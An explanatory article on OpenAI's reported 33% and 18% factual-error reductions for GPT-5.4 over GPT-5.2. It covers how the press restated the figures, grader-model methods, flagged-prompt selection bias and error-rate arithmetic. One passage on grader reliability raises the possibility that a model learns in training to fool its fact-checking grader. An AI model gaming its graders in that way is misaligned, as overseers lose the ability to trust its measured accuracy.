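# GPT-5.4's reduction in factual errors relative to GPT-5.2

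## What OpenAI said in March 2026, and about which models

GPT-5.4 is a large language model, a computer system that learns from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write documents and code, and operate software. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 5 March 2026. Like other such models, it sometimes stated false information as confidently as true information, which researchers call hallucination. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 did this less often than GPT-5.2, a model from three months earlier, and gave two figures for the improvement.

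Both numbers come from one sentence of the launch announcement, in which OpenAI called GPT-5.4 its "most factual model yet". OpenAI compared the two models on "a set of de-identified prompts where users flagged factual errors". These were messages from users who had marked something as factually wrong, with details that could identify the users removed. OpenAI wrote that on these prompts, a single claim from GPT-5.4 was "33% less likely to be false" than one from GPT-5.2, and a whole answer was 18% less likely to contain any error.

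The 33% therefore applies to single statements and the 18% to whole answers. Both figures compare GPT-5.4 with one older OpenAI model, so they don't show how it compared with rivals such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. They were also measured on an unusual set of prompts, taken from conversations in which the user thought ChatGPT had got a fact wrong. OpenAI did not say that the same percentages would apply to everyday use.

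### How the statement became "33% fewer factual errors"

Few news reports kept all of these details, and the one they most often left out was the flagged prompts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quoted the sentence with the flagged prompts included. Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* gave both percentages and the comparison with GPT-5.2, but didn't mention the prompts. Someone who read only these two articles would reasonably think the figures described GPT-5.4's answers in general. Yet two days before the GPT-5.4 launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) had described conversations with flagged errors as "especially hallucination-prone".

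Other outlets reported only one of the numbers or misdescribed the 18% figure. Engadget's *I hope you like spreadsheets, because GPT-5.4 loves them* reported only the 18% and correctly described it as a lower chance of a response containing any errors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.4 is apparently a big spreadsheet fan* gave both numbers correctly in the body of the article but wrote "18% fewer errors" in the summary at the top. Heise's *GPT-5.4* also wrote that complete answers contained 18 percent fewer errors. The number of errors in a response is different from the chance that it contains any. If a model cuts the mistakes in a long answer from four to one, the answer has 75% fewer errors but still counts as a response with an error, so the rate OpenAI reported does not change.

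Gizmodo's *OpenAI, in Desperate Need of a Win, Launches GPT-5.4* departed furthest from OpenAI's statement. It described "individual responses" as 33% less likely to contain errors and the model as 18% less likely to make mistakes "overall", but OpenAI had reported the 33% figure only for single claims. TechCrunch's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with Pro and Thinking versions* correctly applied the 33% to individual claims.

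The shortest version of the claim is in *GPT‑5.4*, a post on Product Hunt, a site where people present new products. In it, Blazhev credited the model with "33% fewer factual errors than its predecessor". The post doesn't mention the flagged prompts or the 18% figure, which is less flattering but arguably closer to a user's experience, since people read whole answers. "Its predecessor" is also vague, because the comparison was with GPT-5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Instant two days earlier.

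"Fewer errors" also turns a rate into a count. "33% less likely to be false" and "33% fewer errors" are interchangeable only if both models make about the same number of claims. Suppose the older model makes 100 claims, and the newer one answers the same questions at greater length, making 150. If each makes 6 false claims, the share of false claims falls from 6% to 4%, a drop of a third, but the number of errors stays the same.

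The short version also makes it easier to forget that the 33% is relative to the old error rate, and doesn't mean that 33 more claims in every hundred are now true. OpenAI sometimes labels which kind of change it is reporting. The GPT-5.4 announcement lists the gain on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, as "17%abs" because the score rose by about 17 percentage points, from 65.8% to 82.7%. In December, OpenAI wrote "30%rel" beside GPT-5.2's factuality figure. The two March percentages have no such label, but "33% less likely" ordinarily means a relative change.

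### GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4

A single OpenAI version number can cover several models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 in three variants, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes the purpose of each. Instant is the fast model for everyday questions, how-to instructions and translation. Thinking is for harder work, such as coding, long documents and mathematics. It is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in intermediate steps before it writes the answer. Pro is for difficult questions where a better answer is worth a longer wait.

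The names differ again in the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. There, the Thinking variant is called just "gpt-5.2".

| Release date | Name in ChatGPT | Name in the API |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | gpt-5.2-chat-latest |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | gpt-5.2 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | gpt-5.2-pro |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | gpt-5.3-chat-latest |
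| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | gpt-5.4 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | gpt-5.4-pro |

The table doesn't include GPT-5.3 Thinking. On 3 March OpenAI updated only the Instant model to 5.3 and wrote that Thinking and Pro would "follow soon". The new Thinking model arrived two days later as GPT-5.4. The only other 5.3 model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released for programming in February. OpenAI said it chose the number 5.4 because the new model incorporated the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and that Instant and Thinking models would develop at different speeds from then on.

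OpenAI's sentence about factual errors gives the baseline only as "GPT-5.2", without naming the variant, but its other documents suggest GPT-5.2 Thinking. The *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, notes that there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking and that GPT-5.2 Thinking is therefore the main model to compare against. GPT-5.4 Thinking also replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT, where the older model stayed available to paying users as a legacy model, with retirement set for 5 June 2026. Nothing in OpenAI's documents suggests that the baseline was GPT-5.2 Instant, which would have been a less demanding comparison because Instant is built for speed, while GPT-5.4 Thinking reasons before it answers.

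The benchmark scores also suggest that "GPT-5.2" in the March announcement means GPT-5.2 Thinking. The announcement lists "GPT-5.2" at 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and at 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had published the same scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December, and the announcement lists GPT-5.2 Pro in a separate column. The 33% and 18% figures therefore very likely compare one Thinking model with another, although OpenAI did not say so in the sentence that gives them.

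In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 Thinking available to ChatGPT subscribers on the Plus, Team and Pro plans, and to Enterprise and Edu customers whose administrators turned on early access. Free users got GPT-5.3 Instant, for which OpenAI had published separate accuracy figures. OpenAI's statement gives no separate result for GPT-5.4 Pro, and it predates GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, two smaller and cheaper models that OpenAI released on 17 March.

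GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's current model. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026). The newest models as of early December, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI said it would stop offering GPT-5.4 to users signed in to ChatGPT from 31 August 2026 but keep it in the API, according to a Chinese news item, *OpenAI：GPT-5.4和GPT-5.4mini将从8月31日起不再向登录ChatGPT的用户提供* (东方财富网, 2026).

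### The terms behind the percentages

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact, though tests differ in how they define and count such statements. OpenAI included a clear example in the demonstrations it published with GPT-5.3 Instant. When asked for the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason, GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was from the previous offseason.

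A *claim* is a single statement that someone can check. The baseball answer contained many, including two true ones, that Soto signed with the Mets and that he became a free agent at 26, and a false one, that his was the biggest signing of the 2025–26 offseason. A *response* is the model's whole answer to one prompt. Here it was a few hundred words on contracts, team payrolls and labor negotiations, and most of it depended on the one false claim.

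These give two ways to measure error. The *claim-level error rate* is the share of all claims, across a set of responses, that are false. The *response-level error rate* is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim, although some tests count only major errors. Suppose a model writes ten responses with twenty claims each, and four claims are false, each in a different response. The claim-level error rate is 4 out of 200, or 2%, and the response-level error rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. As OpenAI noted at the launch of GPT-5.2, claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. The two rates can also fall by different amounts, so one model can reduce its claim-level rate by 33% and its response-level rate by 18%.

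An *absolute reduction* is the old rate minus the new one, in percentage points. A *relative reduction* is that difference divided by the old rate:

relative reduction = (old rate − new rate) ÷ old rate

In the December figures, with web search on, 91.2% of answers from GPT-5.1 Thinking were free of errors, against 93.9% from GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of answers with errors therefore fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. The absolute reduction is 2.7 percentage points. The relative reduction is 2.7 ÷ 8.8, or about 31%, which fits the "30%rel" in OpenAI's text, allowing for rounding.

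Readers cannot tell from a relative figure alone how common errors were to begin with. A fall from 3% to 2% and a fall from 30% to 20% are both relative reductions of 33%, but a model with a 20% error rate is still wrong ten times as often as one with a 2% rate. The December announcement included the underlying rates, but the March 2026 sentence did not.

A model's accuracy can change with *browsing*, which lets it search the web while it answers instead of relying only on what it learned in training. In OpenAI's December test, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave error-free answers 93.9% of the time with search and 88.0% without it.

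*Reasoning effort* is the setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. For GPT-5.4 it ranged from "none", for quick and cheap replies, to "xhigh". The setting can greatly affect benchmark scores. On the telecom part of τ²-bench, in which a model handles customer-service requests using software tools, OpenAI reported 98.9% for GPT-5.4 at xhigh and 64.3% with no reasoning.

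## How OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on prompts that users had flagged

OpenAI announced the 33% and 18% figures without describing the test behind them. Such descriptions usually appear in the system card, and the GPT-5.2 card had a section on hallucinations that explained how OpenAI found the errors. The GPT-5.4 card has no such section. It covers disallowed content, health questions, bias and several other subjects, but not how often the model stated false facts.

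Most of what outsiders know about the test comes from documents that OpenAI published later. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on de-identified ChatGPT conversations that "users of our prior models" had flagged for factual errors. It notes that these conversations do not represent ChatGPT traffic as a whole. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 5 May, names the set "User Flagged Failures" and describes the grading. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for an update to a later model, repeats that description almost word for word, so OpenAI was still using the test five months after it launched GPT-5.4.

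These descriptions match the March sentence so closely that they almost certainly refer to the same test, though the prompts and the grader may have changed between runs. In the August card, OpenAI warned that the graders, datasets and other details of its disallowed-content tests "evolve over time", and that readers generally should not compare scores from different cards.

### From a user's complaint to a percentage

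The test very likely had six steps. OpenAI stated four of them in March, and its other documents make the other two likely.

| Step | Status | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Users flagged answers as factually wrong | Stated | How they flagged them, and which models had answered |
| OpenAI removed identifying details | Stated | How, and how much this changed the questions |
| GPT-5.4 answered the prompts | Stated | How much of each conversation it received |
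| GPT-5.2 answered the same prompts afresh | Inferred | Whether OpenAI used old answers instead |
| A grader model checked the claims | Inferred | Which model, and with what instructions |
| OpenAI compared the error rates | Stated | The rates themselves |

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on prompts where users had flagged an answer as factually wrong. It did not say whether users flagged answers with a feedback button or by objecting in the chat, or whether anyone confirmed that those answers were wrong. Some were probably correct, since people sometimes flag an answer because it contradicts something they believed.

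Removing personal details protects users, but it can also create errors. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported a possible rise in fabricated facts in a different test on de-identified conversations, but suspected that the de-identification was causing false alarms, perhaps more for one model than for the other. OpenAI did not explain how. One possibility is that the software replaces a small company's name with an invented one. A checker would then find no trace of the company and might mark a correct statement as made up.

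To estimate how often GPT-5.4 would produce disallowed content, OpenAI took de-identified conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to recreate the full range of real contexts with this method. The test on flagged prompts may have worked the same way. If so, GPT-5.4 received each conversation up to the user's last message, including any earlier replies from the older model and any mistakes in them.

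It is much more likely that OpenAI had GPT-5.2 answer every prompt again for the comparison than that it graded the answers users had originally flagged. If the conversations came from several earlier models, many of the flagged answers were not GPT-5.2's and could not show how often it was wrong. OpenAI also routinely retests its older models. On requests for help with nonviolent crimes, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.923 in OpenAI's March system card and 0.993 in its April card. The company notes in its cards that comparison values come from the latest versions of the older models. But it never said that GPT-5.2 answered the flagged prompts again, and a later part of this section shows how much this affects the comparison.

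### How a grader model checks an answer

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, which are slow to check by hand, so OpenAI uses a grader model, a language model that looks up another model's claims on the web and marks the false ones. OpenAI described such a grader for GPT-5 in August 2025, for GPT-5.2 in December and for the flagged prompts in May 2026, so it very probably used one for GPT-5.4 in March as well.

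OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed account, including the full instructions for a related test. That test used two public sets of prompts: LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about people, places and broad concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI has not published the instructions for the flagged prompts, and they may differ.

The grading there had two stages. First, OpenAI's o3, an earlier reasoning model, read the prompt and the answer and listed every factual claim relevant to the question. Each claim had to be a single sentence that made sense on its own. In OpenAI's example, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama becomes six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017. o3 skipped fiction and listed repeated claims only once. OpenAI instructed it that one answer could yield up to 100 claims.

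In the second stage, OpenAI split the list of claims into batches of ten and gave each batch to a separate instance of o3, together with the original prompt and answer. Each instance searched the web, up to three times per claim, and marked each claim true, false or unsure, with links and excerpts as evidence. OpenAI also instructed it to check the original answer and not to count an error if the answer was right but the first stage had misstated the claim.

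The error rate depends on how the grader divides an answer into claims. If the answer about Obama gave the wrong years in office, one of its six claims would be false, but a grader that treated each sentence as one claim would find one false claim in two. This is a good reason not to compare claim-level rates from different tests, although the problem is smaller when the same grader divides both models' answers. OpenAI did not explain how it counted claims marked "unsure".

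Another difference is how serious an error must be for a whole answer to count as wrong. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, counted an answer as wrong only if it contained at least one *major* factual error. In March, OpenAI referred to responses that contain "any errors", and the May description of the flagged-prompt test uses the phrase "at least one factual error". A slightly wrong date would therefore probably count against an answer in the flagged-prompt test, but perhaps not in the GPT-5.2 card.

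### How reliable the grader is

OpenAI has published one measurement of the grader's accuracy, from the GPT-5 test on ordinary ChatGPT prompts. People independently judged claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. OpenAI was more cautious when it released GPT-5.2, noting that the models that detected errors "may make errors themselves".

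An agreement rate of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. Suppose that 95 claims in 100 are true. A grader that marks every claim as true would agree with a perfect human checker on 95 of them. A grader with 75% agreement would disagree with the checker on 25, five times the number of false claims. OpenAI may have picked a sample with more false claims than usual, which would make 75% a better result, but it did not describe the sample. Its explanation of the disagreements is plausible, since a model that searches the web for every claim can catch obscure mistakes that a person would miss. But OpenAI published no counts to support that explanation, and no agreement rate for the grader it used on GPT-5.4.

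A comparison between two models can still be useful when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose that 6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 4% of GPT-5.4's are false, a relative reduction of 33%. A grader that catches 80% of the false claims from each model would report 4.8% and 3.2%, still a reduction of 33%. If it also marks 2% of true claims as false, it would report about 6.7% and 5.1%, a reduction of 23%. False alarms that occur at the same rate for both models therefore make the relative improvement look smaller than it is.

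The comparison overstates the improvement if GPT-5.4's errors are harder to catch. Suppose that 6% of both models' claims are false, but the grader catches 80% of GPT-5.2's false claims and only 60% of GPT-5.4's, because the newer model's mistakes are more plausible. The grader would then report error rates of 4.8% and 3.6%, a 25% reduction, even though the true rates are the same.

In the GPT-5 card's section on deception, OpenAI wrote that models can learn during training to fool the graders that score them. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 with a fact-checking grader similar to the one in this test, the model could have become better at passing the check as well as better at getting facts right. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is a realistic worry, and OpenAI did not say whether it had used such a grader in training. Human checks on a sample of answers from both models would have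 helped settle the question.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not give the number of prompts, the absolute error rates, a confidence interval or a breakdown by topic. It also did not say whether the models could browse the web, how much reasoning effort they used or which model graded their answers.

The fewer prompts OpenAI used, the more of the result could be due to chance. Suppose that 40% of GPT-5.2's answers contained an error and 32.8% of GPT-5.4's did, a relative reduction of 18%. If the two models' answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval with 2,000 prompts would run from a reduction of roughly 11% to a reduction of 25%. With 200 prompts, it would run from a reduction of 37% to a small increase, so the test could not show that GPT-5.4 was better. OpenAI has a huge number of conversations to draw on and may well have used thousands of prompts, but readers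 had no way to check.

Web access can change the result just as much. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant reduced hallucinations on flagged conversations by 22.5% with web access and by 9.6% without it. If GPT-5.4 could search during the test, its 33% reduction would partly reflect better searching and use of the results. That would still help people using ChatGPT, but it would help developers much less if they used the model through the API without a search tool.

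If OpenAI tested the two models on the flagged prompts at different times with search on, the results would also reflect changes in its search system and in the internet itself. OpenAI noted this about its scores on BrowseComp, a web-search test that it had run later for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2. Even an older model can do better on a question about recent events if it is tested later, because more has appeared online by then.

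OpenAI noted at the end of the March announcement that it ran its evaluations with reasoning effort at xhigh, the highest setting, except where it specified otherwise. It ran benchmarks in a research environment, where answers can differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. These notes follow the benchmark tables, which don't include the factuality test, so it is unclear whether they apply to it. OpenAI also did not always give both models the same setting. On GDPval, a test of professional work, it ran GPT-5.4 at xhigh and GPT-5.2 at "heavy", a slightly lower level. In December, however, OpenAI had specified that it ran its factuality test with search on and reasoning effort at the maximum.

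OpenAI gave no breakdown by topic for GPT-5.4, so the single average could hide large differences. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI had used a classifier to pick out prompts on business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events, and reported error rates for each, so a lawyer or an accountant could see how the model did in their own field. GPT-5.4's improvement might have been spread evenly across topics, or most of it might have come from one kind of question.

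It is also unclear whether GPT-5.4 had trained on the flagged conversations, or on others like them. OpenAI's training data includes information that users provide or generate, and known mistakes are an obvious thing to train on. Such training would be legitimate, but the model would then do better on the flagged prompts than on new ones. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI warned that two of its security tests used parts of the data it had trained on, so the scores did not show how the model would handle new attacks. It gave no such information about the flagged prompts.

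### Why flagged prompts can favor the newer model

OpenAI chose these prompts because an earlier model had failed on them. That choice alone can make a newer model look better, even if it isn't.

Suppose two models are equally accurate, each answering 19% of questions wrong. Each has learned false answers to 10% of questions and always gets those wrong. On the other 90%, it makes a random error one time in ten, which adds another 9%. If 1,000 people each ask the old model a question, it gets 190 wrong, 100 from learned false answers and 90 from random errors. If users flag all 190 and these become the test, the new model gets 19% of them wrong, as it would with any other questions, because the false answers it has learned are unrelated to the old model's.

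| How the test is run | Old model wrong | New model wrong | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model keeps its flagged answers | 100% | 19% | 81% |
| Old model answers again | 57% | 19% | 67% |
| Old model answers again, and a fifth of the prompts come from its own failures | 27% | 19% | 29% |
| Old model answers again, and no prompts come from its own failures | 19% | 19% | 0% |

If OpenAI used the flagged answers as the baseline, the old model would be wrong every time, because its answers were included for being wrong. When it answers the questions again, it repeats the 100 errors that come from something false it has learned, but gets only about 9 of the other 90 questions wrong. Its error rate falls to 57%, still three times the new model's. Answering again removes the bias from chance errors, but not from errors the model makes every time.

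The bias shrinks further if most of the flagged conversations involved other models whose errors are unrelated to the old model's, as in the third and fourth rows. OpenAI's phrase "prior models" is reassuring because it suggests a mixture, but the company did not say what share came from GPT-5.2. In this example, even a fifth is enough to produce an apparent improvement of 29% between two equally good models.

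The example is deliberately harsh because it assumes that the two models learned entirely different falsehoods. If they had learned the same ones, both would get 57% of the questions wrong in the second row, and the apparent improvement would disappear. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 belong to the same series, and OpenAI described their training data in the same words, so they probably shared many errors. The real bias was therefore likely well below the figures in the table, although nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it.

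OpenAI could have checked for selection bias in two simple ways. It could have reported results separately for conversations that users had flagged with GPT-5.2 and those flagged with older models. If GPT-5.4 was clearly better on both, selection would explain little of the improvement. Or, some weeks after the launch, it could have collected prompts on which users had flagged GPT-5.4 and given them to GPT-5.2. Any bias would then have favored GPT-5.2, so fewer errors from GPT-5.4 would have been strong evidence that it had improved. Choosing prompts without regard to complaints avoids the bias altogether. OpenAI had measured GPT-5.2's factual errors on such prompts, but published no such measurement for GPT-5.4 in March.

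### Why OpenAI uses flagged prompts, and what they miss

A company that wants to fix the errors its customers complain about should check whether its next model still makes them. OpenAI said in the April card that it wanted to focus on cases where factual problems were harming people's experience. Unlike the prompts in many public benchmarks, these are questions that people asked in actual use, and someone minded the mistake enough to report it.

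Difficult prompts also make differences between models easier to see. Suppose a new model gets a third fewer responses wrong than the old one. If the old model gets 6% of 500 ordinary prompts wrong, the new one makes 20 errors instead of 30, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the old model gets 40% of 500 difficult prompts wrong, the new one makes about 133 errors instead of 200, which is very unlikely to be chance. OpenAI gave a similar reason in May, when it described its factuality tests as a "sensitive research signal" that did not measure how common errors were in ordinary use.

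But a conversation enters the set only if someone notices a mistake. People notice mistakes most easily when they know the subject or when the answer contradicts something in front of them. Many baseball fans would have caught the mistake about Juan Soto's contract. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't know the answer, and a confident wrong answer may give them no reason to flag it.

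If the grader works as OpenAI described for GPT-5, it makes up for some of this by checking every relevant claim in the new answers, including claims that no user would have questioned. But the test covers only prompts on which someone had already caught an error. If GPT-5.4 improved mainly on the kinds of mistakes that people notice, the test would overstate its progress on questions where users had to accept the answer without checking it.

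## Why claims improved by 33% but responses by only 18%

OpenAI did not explain in March why the share of false claims fell almost twice as much as the share of responses with an error. Simple arithmetic links the two rates, because there are two ways to work out the average number of false claims in a response:

false claims per response = claims per response × claim-level error rate

false claims per response = response-level error rate × false claims per faulty response

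A faulty response is one with at least one false claim. In the earlier example, ten responses of twenty claims each had a claim error rate of 2% and a response error rate of 40%, with an average of one false claim per faulty response. The first line gives 20 × 2% = 0.4 false claims per response, and the second gives the same result, 40% × 1 = 0.4.

The two lines always agree if both rates count the same errors and the claim-level rate pools the claims from all responses. The flagged-prompt test seems to meet both conditions. In May, OpenAI described its claim-level rate as a percentage of claims "across responses" and counted a response as wrong if it contained any factual error. Combining the two lines gives:

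response-level error rate = claim-level error rate × (claims per response ÷ false claims per faulty response)

GPT-5.4's claim-level error rate was 0.67 times that of GPT-5.2, and its response-level error rate was 0.82 times as high. The ratio of claims per response to false claims per faulty response must therefore have risen by a factor of 0.82 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.22. GPT-5.4 made more claims per response, made fewer false claims per faulty response, or both.

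### More claims per response

A response with more claims has more chances to contain an error. Suppose that each claim has the same probability *p* of being false, and that errors are independent, so one false claim doesn't make another more likely. A response with *n* claims then has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of being free of errors, which gives:

response-level error rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

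As realistic starting values for the formula, we can use the error rates from OpenAI's December card, which the news site Aigazine reports as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking on ordinary prompts. The formula matches these two rates if each response has about 7.4 claims. That number isn't an estimate of how many claims GPT-5.2 made per response, because OpenAI counted every factual error in the claim-level rate but only major ones in the response-level rate.

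The table shows what happens in this illustrative example when the share of false claims falls by 33%.

| Illustrative example | Claims per response | False claims | Responses with an error | Reduction in responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 7.4 | 0.80% | 5.8% | – |
| New model, same number of claims | 7.4 | 0.54% | 3.9% | 32% |
| New model, more claims | 9.0 | 0.54% | 4.7% | 18% |

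When errors are this rare, nearly every faulty response contains just one, so the error rates for claims and responses fall by almost the same percentage unless the number of claims per response changes. For the response rate to fall by only 18%, GPT-5.4 has to make about 9 claims per response, 22% more than GPT-5.2. Each answer would contain more information but only 18% fewer false statements.

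Errors in real answers are probably not independent. The best available check is OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, an August 2025 chart that includes the average number of correct claims per response. For GPT-5 Thinking, it shows 7.2 correct claims and a claim-level error rate of 4.5%, which implies about 7.5 claims per response. The formula then predicts that 29% of responses contain an error, but OpenAI reported 4.8%. Much of that difference must come from OpenAI counting only responses with a major error, and some may come from errors occurring together in the same response.

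The same chart shows that the claim-level rate doesn't always fall more than the response-level rate. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the share of false claims fell by 65% and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%, perhaps because major errors fell faster than minor ones. That can't explain the gap for GPT-5.4, because in March 2026 OpenAI counted responses with "any errors".

### Errors that cluster in the same responses

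One wrong belief can lead to several false statements, as it did in GPT-5.2 Instant's answer about the baseball offseason. If a newer model makes fewer errors in such answers but still makes at least one in each, its claim-level error rate falls while its response-level error rate stays the same.

In an illustrative example, two models each write 1,000 responses with ten claims apiece:

| Illustrative example | Old model | New model | Reduction |
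|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 600 of 10,000 (6.0%) | 402 of 10,000 (4.0%) | 33% |
| Faulty responses | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 18% |
| False claims per faulty response | 3.00 | 2.45 | 18% |

Two different improvements could produce these totals. The new model might make fewer errors in most of the 200 faulty responses and get 36 of them completely right. Or it might fix only the 36 worst responses, which averaged 5.5 false claims each, and leave the other 164 unchanged.

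A model can also correct the mistake a user flagged but make a different one, so the response still counts as faulty. OpenAI began to separate these cases in July, when it tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on flagged conversations. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged mistakes significantly less often. OpenAI published no such comparison for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

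Clustering can explain the whole gap only if GPT-5.2's faulty responses averaged at least 1.22 false claims each. That average would have to fall by 18% to account for the gap, and it can't fall below one because every faulty response has at least one false claim. Long answers to difficult questions could easily average 1.22 false claims, but short answers might not.

### High starting error rates

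The response-level rate also falls more slowly if most responses contained errors to begin with. If the model eliminates a third of its errors, a response that had three independent errors will usually still have at least one. The next table applies the formula for independent errors to responses with ten claims, again cutting the share of false claims by 33%.

| Illustrative starting claim-level rate | Responses with an error before | Responses with an error after | Reduction |
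|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 6.5% | 32% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 28.9% | 28% |
| 15% | 80.3% | 65.3% | 19% |
| 25% | 94.4% | 84.0% | 11% |

If 15% of claims are false at the start, the reductions are almost the same as OpenAI's, even though the answers don't get longer and one error never leads to another. The average number of false claims in a faulty response also falls, from 1.87 to 1.54, but only because errors have become rarer everywhere.

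It would be surprising if 80% of GPT-5.2's responses to the flagged prompts contained an error. In December, OpenAI found errors in about 6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers with search and 12% without it. The rate on the flagged prompts was no doubt higher, because they were harder and even a minor error probably counted, but 80% would be about seven times the rate without search.

The overall share of responses with an error can be much lower if the prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose that four-fifths of the prompts are easy, with 1% of claims false, and one-fifth are very hard, with 25% false. The old model then makes an error in about 27% of its responses. If the share of false claims falls by 33% on both kinds of prompt, the new model makes an error in 22% of its responses, a reduction of 17%. Most of the false claims come from the hard prompts, where 84% of the new model's responses still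 contain an error. This seems more realistic than assuming that the flagged prompts are all equally hard.

### What answer lengths suggest about GPT-5.4

OpenAI did not explain the difference for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's claims improved by 23% and its responses by only 3% relative to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI attributed to a larger number of claims per response. The same explanation may apply to GPT-5.4, since the two gaps are of similar size. The ratio of claims per response to false claims per faulty response rose by about 22% for GPT-5.4 and 26% for GPT-5.5.

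OpenAI did not publish how many claims GPT-5.4 made in its answers to the flagged prompts. The closest substitute is the length of its answers on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians' work. OpenAI reported average lengths in characters in March and again in April, after updating the test and recomputing older models' scores.

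| Average answer length, in characters | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, March | 2,676 | 3,311 | +24% |
| HealthBench, April | 2,645 | 2,275 | −14% |
| HealthBench Professional, April | 3,400 | 3,308 | −3% |

The March figures are consistent with GPT-5.4 simply making more claims. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, a 24% increase would account for the entire gap. The April figures suggest the opposite. If GPT-5.4 made 14% fewer claims per response, its faulty responses must have contained about 30% fewer false claims on average to produce OpenAI's two percentages.

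OpenAI didn't explain why GPT-5.4's answers were so much shorter in April. GPT-5.2's average length hardly changed, so a change that affected all models equally probably isn't the reason. OpenAI may have tested a newer version of GPT-5.4, since its cards use the latest versions of older models for comparison, or it may have run the model with different settings. The March lengths are probably the better guide to the 33% and 18% figures because OpenAI published the lengths and the figures on the same day, though it didn't say whether both tests used the same version and settings.

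Length is also a poor measure of how many claims an answer contains. In March, OpenAI noted that GPT-5.4 asked for missing context much less often than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench. A question to the user usually contains few factual claims, so GPT-5.4 could have made more claims in the same number of characters. GPT-5.5's HealthBench answers were only 2% longer than GPT-5.4's in the April results, yet OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 made more claims per response on the flagged prompts.

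A combination of causes is more likely than any single one. Suppose that GPT-5.2 made ten claims per response and 5% of them were false, so that 40% of its responses contained an error. With a third fewer false claims, the formula gives 28% fewer faulty responses. If GPT-5.4 also made 17% more claims per response, the reduction would be 18%. Both a 40% starting rate and slightly longer answers would be plausible on difficult prompts.

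OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the average number of claims per response for both models. Its grader has to list the claims before checking them, so the company almost certainly has these numbers.

### What the two figures mean for readers

The 33% figure is the more useful one for someone who checks every claim. If 6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, a fact-checker would find about six false claims in every hundred, compared with about four in every hundred from GPT-5.4. The fact-checker would have fewer mistakes to correct but would still have to check all hundred claims. If GPT-5.4 also made 22% more claims, a document that used to contain 100 would contain 122, about five of them false, and could take longer to check.

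The 18% matters more to someone who needs a document without any errors, such as a set of instructions to be printed and handed out. How much it helps depends on the starting rate:

| Illustrative share of GPT-5.2 responses with an error | GPT-5.4, after an 18% reduction | Additional error-free responses per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.9% | 1 |
| 40% | 32.8% | 7 |
| 80% | 65.6% | 14 |

In the middle row, about a third of GPT-5.4's responses would still contain an error. If errors in different responses are independent, a report combining five responses would be error-free 8% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 14% of the time with GPT-5.4.

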